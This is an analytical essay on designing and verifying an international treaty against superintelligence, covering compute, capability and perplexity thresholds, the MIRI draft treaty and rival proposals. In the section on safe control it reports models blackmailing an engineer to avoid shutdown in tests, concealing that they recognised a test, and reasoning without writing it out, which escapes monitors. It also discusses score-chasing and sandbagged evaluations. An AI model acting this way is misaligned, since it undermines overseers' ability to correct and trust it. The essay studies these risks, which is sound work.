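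The Associated Press story in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), describes the definition differently. It refers to a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability and doesn't mention matching that ability or a broad range of tasks. Both current models would probably be legal under that wording. The second half of the definition also has a problem, because undermining a government is much easier than destroying humanity. A model that was very good at running disinformation campaigns might qualify. Other states would presumably also want a treaty to include their own governments.

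The bill covers systems that somebody could "easily" modify, so a company could not defend a dangerous model by pointing to safeguards that a user can quickly remove. The Beijing red lines left open whether such safeguards would be a defense.

### Why final capability comes too late

All of these definitions describe what a finished system can do, so an inspector who visits a data centre halfway through a training run cannot apply them. If the finished system turns out to be superintelligent, the banned system already exists, and its developer may be using it or a thief may have copied it. MIRI's definition is the hardest to test, because no one could prove conclusively that a system can destroy humanity unless it did so.

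A treaty that waited until a company put a model on sale would act even later. In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published internal measurements of Anthropic's models, including some unreleased ones. It uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and an unreleased model from November scored 186.3, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Epoch AI, which created the index, finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, the unreleased model was about six months ahead of the one on sale.

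Drafters therefore look for proxies, which are quantities that track capability reasonably well and that inspectors can measure earlier or more easily. MIRI's presumption shows how a proxy can fit into a legal definition. It works like drug laws that treat possession above a certain weight as evidence of intent to supply, so an inspector needs only to measure the amount. But the presumption also covers people who aren't trying to build superintelligence, such as a laboratory that trains a very large model of proteins without asking for approval.

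### Compute thresholds

Most of the FLOP in a training run are multiplications and additions. A common rule of thumb puts the total for a language model at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A thousand H100 chips running at ordinary efficiency would take about six months to do this much computation. The developer knows the amount before the run starts, and an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. No other proxy is available so early.

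But a fixed number of operations buys more capability every year, as developers find better algorithms and better data. The trend that Scher and colleagues cite is that the computing needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. If something takes *C* operations today, it will take *C*/3ᵗ after *t* years. To find out when a capability that now takes 10²⁵ FLOP will take only 10²⁴, set 3ᵗ = 10:

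*t* = ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.303 / 1.099 ≈ 2.1 years.

So a developer who obeyed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could, after about two years, legally train a model as capable as one trained with ten times that much compute today. Matching DeepSeek-R1, which used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would become legal after only 15 months. A treaty could lower its limit threefold every year to compensate, but within several years the limit would cover computers that ordinary university departments own. A treaty could instead restrict research that reduces the compute needed for training, as the MIRI draft does.

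The threefold figure is a statistical estimate. Epoch AI, for instance, separates the effect of better software from that of more computing by comparing the capability trend with data on how much compute each model used. It is even less clear whether the trend would continue under a treaty. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements save little compute in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, one technique cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If much of the threefold gain depends on scale in this way, developers kept below a low limit would progress more slowly, and the 2.1-year estimate would be too short. If AI speeds up research on algorithms, the estimate would be too long. With a tenfold gain each year, for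 example, the same step would take one year.

Training had already become much more efficient by December 2026, when Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that pushed the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. Two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use that figure as their threshold. McCandlish added that because the laws rely on it, they did not cover the Hugging Face incident. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which it thinks would affect its own models more than most competitors'.

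*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an anonymous forum post, called the news "really bad" for proposed treaties that depend on verifying compute. A reply noted that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more than 10²⁶. The news weakens the MIRI draft less than the post suggests, because the draft's limit is a hundred times lower than 10²⁶. But the limit applies only to single training runs, and Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier indefinitely without any one run exceeding 10²⁶. Much of a company's computing goes to experiments and to generating synthetic training data, which a per-run limit does not count.

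### Capability thresholds

A treaty could instead forbid models that score above a certain level on agreed tests. Better algorithms do not weaken this limit. Inspectors still need a model to test, but they could test unfinished versions at intervals during training rather than wait for a superintelligence.

The first difficulty is that a test shows only the abilities the testers manage to draw out. A better prompt, better tools or further training may reveal more. Developers train most models in two stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text, and reinforcement learning then improves it at tasks such as coding. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at prediction after pretraining, yet their capability scores were 127 and 149, a gap equal to about 19 months of progress at the frontier. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain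 to reinforcement learning. An inspector who found GPT-4o harmless would therefore have learned little about what OpenAI could make from a base of similar quality. The bill's phrase "can easily be modified" might cover such cases, but a large programme of reinforcement learning probably would not count as easy.

Developers, like models, can deliberately lower test scores. They normally want high scores, but under a treaty they would want low ones for any model close to the limit. Kaplan regards a low score on a broad capability index as fairly hard to fake, because the company would have to make its product worse or lie to auditors, who have a good chance of catching it. This is convincing for a model on sale, but if only the company's staff use the model, the developer could give inspectors a weakened version and keep the full one.

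A treaty would also have to specify which tests to use, and any fixed test eventually becomes too easy to measure further progress. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't memorized the answer key cannot score much above 93%, and a treaty limit of 95% would never have stopped anyone. Tests of long tasks have a similar ceiling. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the evaluation group METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, could work for at least 16 hours, which was near the most METR could measure without new tasks.

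Replacing outdated tests keeps the measure useful but reopens the argument about what to measure. Anthropic's index pools internal and public benchmarks using item response theory, as the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes. This method from exam design places test-takers and tests on the same scale, so it can compare models that took different tests. The scores still depend on the evaluator's choices. Anthropic gives o3 a score of 149, while Epoch AI gives it 147. Two points are about seven weeks of progress, which could matter to a company close to a treaty's limit. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so Fable 5.2's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra may partly reflect that difference.

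### Perplexity as a speed limit

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different yardstick in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ".

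Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the next three tokens in a document. Those tokens carry one, two and three bits of surprise, an average of two bits. The perplexity is 2² = 4, so the model did as well as if it had faced four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

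Researchers usually quote the average surprise itself, in natural logarithms instead of bits, and call it log-perplexity or loss. On a set of files from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, which looks small given the difference in capability between the two models.

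The idea came a week earlier from OpenAI's chief scientist, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Predicting text is mathematically equivalent to compressing it, since a good predictor needs fewer bits to record what comes next. Pachocki thinks that surprising new abilities emerge mainly through progress on compression. If so, loss could serve as a warning before anyone has designed a test for those abilities, and before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 (passage quoted in full in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would commit not to pass a first limit until they had, for example, a successor to today's main monitoring method, reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works.

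OpenAI is already close to that range. An unreleased model from November had a log-perplexity of 0.732. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the faster pace continued, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in early 2027, so a limit at that level would affect it almost immediately.

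Neither OpenAI post sets such a limit, however. Altman and Brockman do not specify the first level, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on their post, Downes (2026) dismissed it as a fancy way of "saying there are no limits". That is harsh for an opening proposal, but it is accurate about the text so far. Altman and Brockman also want a limit relative to people, but language models have been better than people at guessing the next word for years, so human perplexity is not a useful zero point for measuring how far AI is ahead.

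Kaplan replied to Pachocki in an article of 4 December. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" and wants the companies to work together on shared measures, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

The most damaging problem with a limit on loss is that loss does not measure the capability that reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower capability score (137 against 149). A limit set between the two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had the same loss of 0.279 while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

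The second drawback is that a developer could easily game the measure. It could worsen its model's measured loss, for example by changing the last phase of pretraining, and then get the ability back through reinforcement learning. The company would give up almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. Zach Stein-Perlman made much the same objection in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. Davidmanheim thought loss was still harder to game than most alternatives, short of deliberate sabotage.

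Kaplan's third point is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. A flaw in one training task can teach a model to chase its score at the expense of what people wanted. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent Claude models, those with stronger base models showed less misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan rightly treats this as preliminary, because Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at noticing that it was in a test. OpenAI worries instead about stronger base models, because as loss falls, models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, which leaves less for monitors that read their reasoning. Kaplan accepts that this is happening but expects the AI systems that do the monitoring to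 improve as well, and neither company has the evidence to settle the matter.

Loss also can't be compared directly between companies, because it is an average per token and their models split text into tokens differently. If a passage carries 12 units of surprise, a model that splits it into 10 tokens has a loss of 1.2 and one that splits it into 15 has a loss of 0.8, although both predict it equally well. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would be stricter for Anthropic. OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment is easy, which is true if everyone measures surprise per character on the same text. But the companies currently use different texts, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, lists training data among the other differences that make the scores hard to compare or regulate.

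Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examines reasoning models with public weights. Among models with equally good base predictions, capability scores still rose about 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov cautions that it may not, especially once a limit has made reinforcement learning the main way to improve.

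Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes figures for AI's share of the company's research. This combination would be harder to game than any single number, but it would also give a reluctant state four measurements to dispute, which is a serious drawback in a treaty. Compute limits miss a great deal, but two governments that distrust each other can both check them by counting chips.

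## What would a treaty against superintelligence forbid and require?

The most detailed public draft of such a treaty relies on counting chips. Scher and colleagues at MIRI published it in November 2025 as an appendix of fifteen articles, each with a commentary. The version of the paper they presented in 2026 at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI omits the appendix. They offer the draft as an illustration and describe its numbers as guesses. They cite precedents, mostly from arms control, for nearly every article, but warn that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a rule, not that the rule would work for AI.

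The core duty, in Article I, is that no party may develop or deploy superintelligence, or try to, and each must prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence, parties must also avoid "activities that materially advance toward ASI", which later articles specify. The duty is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear states promise not to help others get the bomb. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea got it anyway. Scher and colleagues think that even one such failure with superintelligence could be as dangerous as a nuclear war, so their draft goes further and requires parties to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop development in states that have not joined. Those states also lose access to new AI chips.

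### Who would decide

The draft is above all a deal between the United States and China, which start as the only members of its Executive Council. The council acts only by consensus, so either country can block a proposal. It sets policy and the budget, and appoints the director-general of the Coalition Technical Body, which tracks chips, monitors their use and decides which research to restrict. Either country can also veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the director-general can change a compute threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

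Scher and colleagues see the consensus rule as protection against pressure to relax the limits, but it would also make them harder to tighten. A fixed limit in FLOP allows more capable systems as algorithms improve, so a council that could not agree to lower it would in effect be relaxing it. Challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site, also need consensus, so the two states most able to cheat could each block an inspection on their own territory. Both would still run their own intelligence efforts and receive everything the technical body learns.

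Other countries would have very little say. The council can invite them to its discussions, but amendments need only the agreement of its own members. The United States and China could therefore change the agreement after India or France joined, without the consent of either. India and France seem unlikely to accept this without seats on the council, which the draft leaves open to negotiation.

### Limits on training

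Article IV sets different rules for different amounts of computing:

- Anyone may carry out a training run of up to 10²² FLOP without telling the authorities.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must report the run in advance and show the technical body all the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, must approve it in writing. The technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and pause the run if it finds something worrying.
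- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- Further training of a model that already exists is illegal above 10²³ FLOP.

Monitored runs may use only techniques on an approved list that the technical body maintains. The list is meant to slow progress and to help inspectors detect illegal research, since an unlisted method in a developer's training code is evidence that such research took place. A British drug company that wanted to train a general model with 10²³ FLOP would have to use listed methods and show its data to foreign inspectors, and either the United States or China could veto the run. The technical body can make exceptions for safety tests, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, but the United States and China can each veto these too.

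The upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low by present standards. A run of that size would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. MIRI concedes that any figure is a gamble, because nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would take. It is betting that 10²⁴ FLOP isn't enough with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement starts, and that secret research won't make unmonitored runs below 10²² FLOP dangerous.

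MIRI defends the low figure by comparing the world to a driver in fog who should brake because there is a cliff at an unknown distance ahead. This is a good argument for caution, but negotiators can't use it to decide how much caution is justified, because braking delays the driver by only a few minutes, whereas the halt could last for decades.

The agreement has a separate limit for existing models because developers have already released the weights of many powerful ones. No government can recall those weights, but it can still try to prevent people from substantially improving the models. The wording of the limit needs work, however. According to the commentary, the 10²³ limit is meant for models older than the agreement, but Article IV applies it to every post-training run, meaning any training after the initial phase. A company that used 2 × 10²³ FLOP to pretrain a new model and the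 same amount for reinforcement learning would break the rule, even though its total was well under 10²⁴.

The draft also does not specify whether successive runs on one model count together. Ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would each be legal, but their total would be nine times the limit. Inspectors would see each run and could refuse it, so the draft effectively leaves the decision to them.

### Why sixteen chips?

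A limit on training achieves little if people can train models in secret, so Article V covers the hardware. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party must find every cluster of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, register it and place it in a declared facility open to monitoring. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, share a fast connection or work on a task together. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed this threshold.

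Owners would ketheir property. Large data centres could mostly stay where they are. Smaller clusters would move to a monitored site, and their owners would use them over the internet. Sixteen H100s, roughly the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

The number looks arbitrary until one works out how long such a cluster would take to reach the training limits. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI. Real training runs waste some of that capacity, so suppose the chips reach half their peak speed:

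16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

Reaching the forbidden level would then take

10²⁴ / (7.9 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years.

Reaching 10²² FLOP would take a hundredth of that, about 15 days. Scher and colleagues give times half as long (two years for the larger total and 7.3 days for 10²² FLOP) because they assume 8-bit arithmetic. The chips perform 8-bit operations, which are less precise, twice as fast, and each one counts as a full operation under the draft.

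The size limit therefore does not keep small owners below the monitoring threshold, which anyone with 16 chips could pass in about two weeks. The only safeguard would be the legal duty to report the run. But the limit does mean that an illegal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about four years. That is a long time to keep a project secret, and the agreement's thresholds might change before the run ended.

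This protection depends on the clusters staying separate. If 16 groups with 16 chips each could train one model together, training on their combined 256 chips would take only three months. The draft therefore also restricts research on distributed training, which spreads a training run across distant sites. MIRI followed up in April 2026 with a study of how to detect such operations during a pause.

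The size limit does much less to restrict further training of existing models. At the same speed, 16 chips would reach the 10²³ limit on further training in just under five months, or about ten weeks with 8-bit arithmetic. An unregistered laboratory could plausibly do this with an openly released model more capable than any the agreement would let it build. The largest models need too much memory to be retrained in full on 16 chips, but many smaller ones do not.

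Lowering the limit to eight chips, which Scher and colleagues mention as a possibility, would double all these times. It would also mean searching for smaller clusters, which are harder to find. They consider clusters of 100,000 chips easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably easy too, but expect those below 100 to be quite difficult. MIRI says that even a cluster of 16, the current limit, already "probably isn't reliably monitorable". The limit is thus a compromise between how much damage a hidden cluster could do and how small a cluster the authorities could hope to find.

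Articles VI and VII cover the production and use of AI chips. Factories that the technical body cannot monitor must stop making AI chips, and the council may cap yearly production so that no country can stockpile enough for a quick breakout. If nobody can verify how the chips in a declared facility are being used, the operator must switch them off. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status would complicate membership. Scher and colleagues suggest it could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

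### Restrictions on research

Article VIII is probably the most controversial part of the draft. It restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, distributed training, AI chip manufacturing, and faster or more efficient chip designs. The technical body would decide which research is "controlled", meaning it may continue under monitoring, and which is prohibited. Nobody could fund, publish or teach prohibited research, or host the people doing it.

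Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that a treaty must do so because AI capability comes from both computing and algorithms, and would keep growing if only one were limited. If the computing needed to train a given model keeps falling threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in about 4.2 years, and the owner of 16 chips could then train it in about two weeks without permission. An analysis MIRI published in December 2025 suggests that the computing needed to match existing models might be falling sixtyfold a year, in which case this hundredfold drop would take less than 14 months. Without restrictions on research, the authorities would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable and perhaps impossible.

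They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equivalent to nearly two years of progress. A comparable discovery during a halt could make the thresholds obsolete before the council had met. An approach other than deep learning might also need far less computing from the start, and counting chips would then be of little use.

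This is a strong argument that compute limits alone would not last. It is a weaker argument for this article, because the line between permitted and forbidden research is hard to draw. The draft encourages work on specific applications such as drug discovery, robotics and climate modelling. But a chemist who trains a protein model may find a method that also makes language models cheaper to train. Article IX requires each country to set up a secure system for reporting and containing such accidental discoveries. Each country would also need a domestic agency with the power to punish offenders. The draft offers no test for borderline cases beyond the judgement of the technical body, which can also change which research is forbidden.

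American courts might not accept this. The closest precedent is the "born secret" doctrine of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats certain information about nuclear weapons as restricted from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Courts have never fully tested the doctrine against the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Machine learning would be an even harder case, because its methods are already in textbooks and have many harmless uses.

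### What would stop and what would continue

The table applies the draft to work that companies, universities and chipmakers do now.

| Activity | Position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a successor to GPT-6.2 Astra | Illegal |
| A large programme of reinforcement learning on an existing model | Illegal above 10²³ FLOP |
| Designing a faster AI chip | Prohibited, or allowed under monitoring, as the technical body decides |
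| Training a mid-sized language model at a university | Needs approval from both inspectors |
| Training a very large model for self-driving cars | Needs a special exception |
| Selling AI chips to another party | Tracked, and normally approved |
| Selling chipmaking machines to another party | Needs American and Chinese consent |
| Offering today's chatbots and coding agents | Continues, in monitored facilities |
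| Training a small model with less than 10²² FLOP | Continues without approval |
| Selling ordinary phone and computer chips to another party | Continues without restriction |

For most users, little would change at first. Existing services would stay available but improve slowly, if at all. People could still look for better prompts, because prompting does not alter a model's parameters.

The draft treaty would allow all models released before an agreement to stay in use, which was an easier decision in 2025 than it is now. The commentary says that as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing the creation of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that if a model could largely automate AI research, a treaty would have to control the use of models as well as their training. OpenAI's agents are still some way from automating the whole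 process, but they already finish many shorter research tasks unaided. If governments adopted the draft today, many systems that can do parts of the prohibited research would keep running, and inspectors would need to know what each of them was working on. Scher and colleagues expected this kind of monitoring to be more invasive and perhaps unreliable. The problem grows with every generation of models that companies release before an agreement.

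### A route in stages

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once. They sketch six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation:

1. The American and Chinese leaders promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries start to track their chips.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems, and warn each other before large training runs.
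3. They negotiate limits on training and test ways of verifying them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on alignment, while governments deal with problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The draft would prohibit superintelligence only until certain conditions are met, and its sponsors hope that people will one day meet them.

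The plan is attractive because its early stages are far easier to accept than the later ones, but no limit on training applies until the fourth stage. Before then, AI would keep improving and chips would keep spreading, both of which Scher and colleagues acknowledge make a halt harder to enforce. Two governments could stay at the second stage for years, on good terms and fully informed about each other's progress towards superintelligence, without agreeing to limit training. MIRI hopes that an alarming accident or a surge of public support would push governments to the later stages.

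Governments have a reason to begin even without such a push. *The Closing Window* (2026), which takes the MIRI plan as its model of a workable halt, is about preserving governments' ability to restrain AI if they later conclude that the risks are unacceptable. Registering chips and developing verification methods would serve that purpose, and a government could do both without deciding whether it wants a ban.

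### Rival designs

Other proposals differ from MIRI's mainly in what they would allow to continue, and for whom. A treaty that only banned a list of capabilities, such as the five Beijing lines, would permit a training run of any size as long as the finished system lacked the listed capabilities. It would leave most research unrestricted but have the usual drawbacks of a capability threshold.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, is closer in spirit to MIRI's. It aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, first through national laws and then through international institutions. *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024) lists the plan's safety conditions: no AI may improve other AIs, break out of its environment or be "unbounded", and a cap on general intelligence would keep systems below superhuman level.

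These conditions alone would let people keep inventing better training methods, as long as they did so without AI. MIRI would ban that research too. In reply to the plan's announcement, one reader said its main weakness was the difficulty of blocking progress in algorithms by monitoring large data centres. MIRI's research restrictions are meant to close that gap.

The ControlAI plan could be stricter than MIRI's draft in another respect. It bans AIs from improving "found systems", meaning systems that developers obtain through mathematical optimisation instead of writing them by hand. ControlAI said that this definition exempted most software, but another reader pointed out that it seems to include nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT. A programmer who asked a chatbot to help improve a small medical model might break the rule, even if MIRI's draft would allow the project. *Critique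 of The Narrow Path* considers the conditions costly and likely to be unpopular. They have become costlier since 2024 because AI now writes so much of the code at AI companies.

A third approach would exempt one organisation from the limits imposed on everyone else. In *Taking control*, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI (2023) combined a compute cap with a joint laboratory called MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium. Miotti had already helped to draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which would have regulated training from 10²¹ FLOP and banned it above 10²⁴, the figure MIRI later chose. MIRI's proposal includes no joint laboratory, although Scher and colleagues suggest a single, globally monitored project as one of the conditions for ending the halt.

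The usual objection to a joint laboratory is that a limit on training can't be justified if one developer is exempt. If training beyond the limit might be catastrophic, the laboratory should stay below it too, and if not, states will ask why their own hospitals and armies may not cross it. Supporters can correctly reply that part of the danger comes from competition, and that a laboratory without rivals could stop when it saw a warning sign. But this helps only if the sign appears in time and the people in charge agree on what it means.

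The most concrete version is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a self-described work in progress from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It proposes an organisation modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite consortium. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important to the chip supply chain. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone, but major decisions would need two thirds. In MIRI's council, the United States could pass nothing without China. Forethought would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because it assumes the United States would not accept that. It would also leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

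The purpose of this project is to build superintelligence, which MIRI's draft is meant to prevent. The project would pay companies to do training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they otherwise would. Forethought accepts that this could bring AGI sooner, because it would give the project a lead long enough to slow down at dangerous moments. Everyone else would need permission only for training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and would have to show that the model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. Smaller runs and research on algorithms could continue freely.

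Anthony Aguirre uses the same 10²⁷ figure in a worked example in Keep the Future Human. The example begins with an American pause that the US government could lift if other countries refused to follow. Aguirre's rules would let a company train a far larger model than MIRI would allow, but they would also limit how fast an AI system may run, to 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at full speed. MIRI's draft has no general limit of that kind.

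A higher threshold makes cheating much easier to detect. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 230 H100s 100 days at half their peak speed, and that many chips would fit in a modest building. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 230,000 H100s over the same period, more than anyone could easily hide. However, Anthropic could have trained most of its 2026 Claude models without permission under Forethought's suggested threshold, since they took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the joint project would have had no monopoly. The draft lets the project change the threshold as algorithms improve, and the project would probably have to start by lowering it.

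## Why make development wait for scientific consensus on safe control?

The designs from MIRI, ControlAI and Forethought differ over who might one day build superintelligence, but all of them would make most developers wait. The Statement on Superintelligence would make them wait for a scientific consensus on safe control, but it does not argue for that condition. Its supporters' case comes down to four premises:

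1. No existing method gives assurance that a system far more capable than people would stay under their control.
2. The first serious failure of such a system could be irreversible.
3. Experts disagree widely about how likely that failure is.
4. When a gamble is irreversible, affects everyone and has unknown odds, the people who want to take it must show that it is safe.

Evidence can count for or against the first three. The fourth is a moral principle, and someone could accept the others and still reject it.

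### Premise 1: no method gives assurance

Much of the recent evidence on both sides comes from Anthropic. When testers put the company's Claude 4 models in fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to fix this. Training a model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the sample answers also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more training data it fell to about 1%.

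The team then tried training the model on conversations in which a user has the ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. These conversations look nothing like the test, yet they produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broader audit. This is progress, because it shows that alignment training can carry over to situations unlike the training examples.

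Training on scenarios that closely resembled the test reduced misbehaviour in the test but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. A developer who ran only that test would have thought the problem was solved.

In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic about the general pattern. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier study, which found that some methods transfer and some don't. Developers still have to run more tests to find out which kind they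 have. Safety training for a superintelligence would also have to transfer much further. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, which had been enough until models started to act through software tools.

Another way to gain assurance would be to look inside a model and identify its goals. Lindsey's team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how the networks work, but now focuses more on research that could help within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering", as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

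The more practical work has had successes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description has probably captured something real. The method revealed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was in a test without saying so, which is a reason to trust behavioural tests less. Meanwhile, as Lindsey notes, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for people to read.

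Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is "very worried" about future ones (Hubinger, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). That seems a fair reading of the evidence. The first premise holds because none of this work assures us that we could control a system far more capable than the people testing it, though that doesn't mean control would fail.

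### Premise 2: the first failure could be final

Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive most AI disasters, including wars and engineered pandemics, but not a system capable of permanently disempowering people. They also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at that level of capability, when it would be too late to learn from a mistake.

Dean Ball, probably the Statement's best-known critic, doubts this picture. He was the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, then moved to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90%, but in a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that AI would need decades of new equipment and infrastructure before it could run the physical world. He also thinks a power-seeking AI would be more likely to create economic value,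 as successful corporations do, than to stage an uprising.

This is a good reason to doubt an overnight takeover, but a gradual one could be just as hard to undo. People might be unable to switch off a system that had made itself rich and indispensable, and Ball himself worries that humans could lose control of society without any model going rogue. The incidents of July 2026 show that companies can recover when today's agents misbehave. But the premise is only that a failure of a much stronger system *could* be irreversible, which Ball's argument does not rule out.

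### Premise 3: experts disagree about the risk

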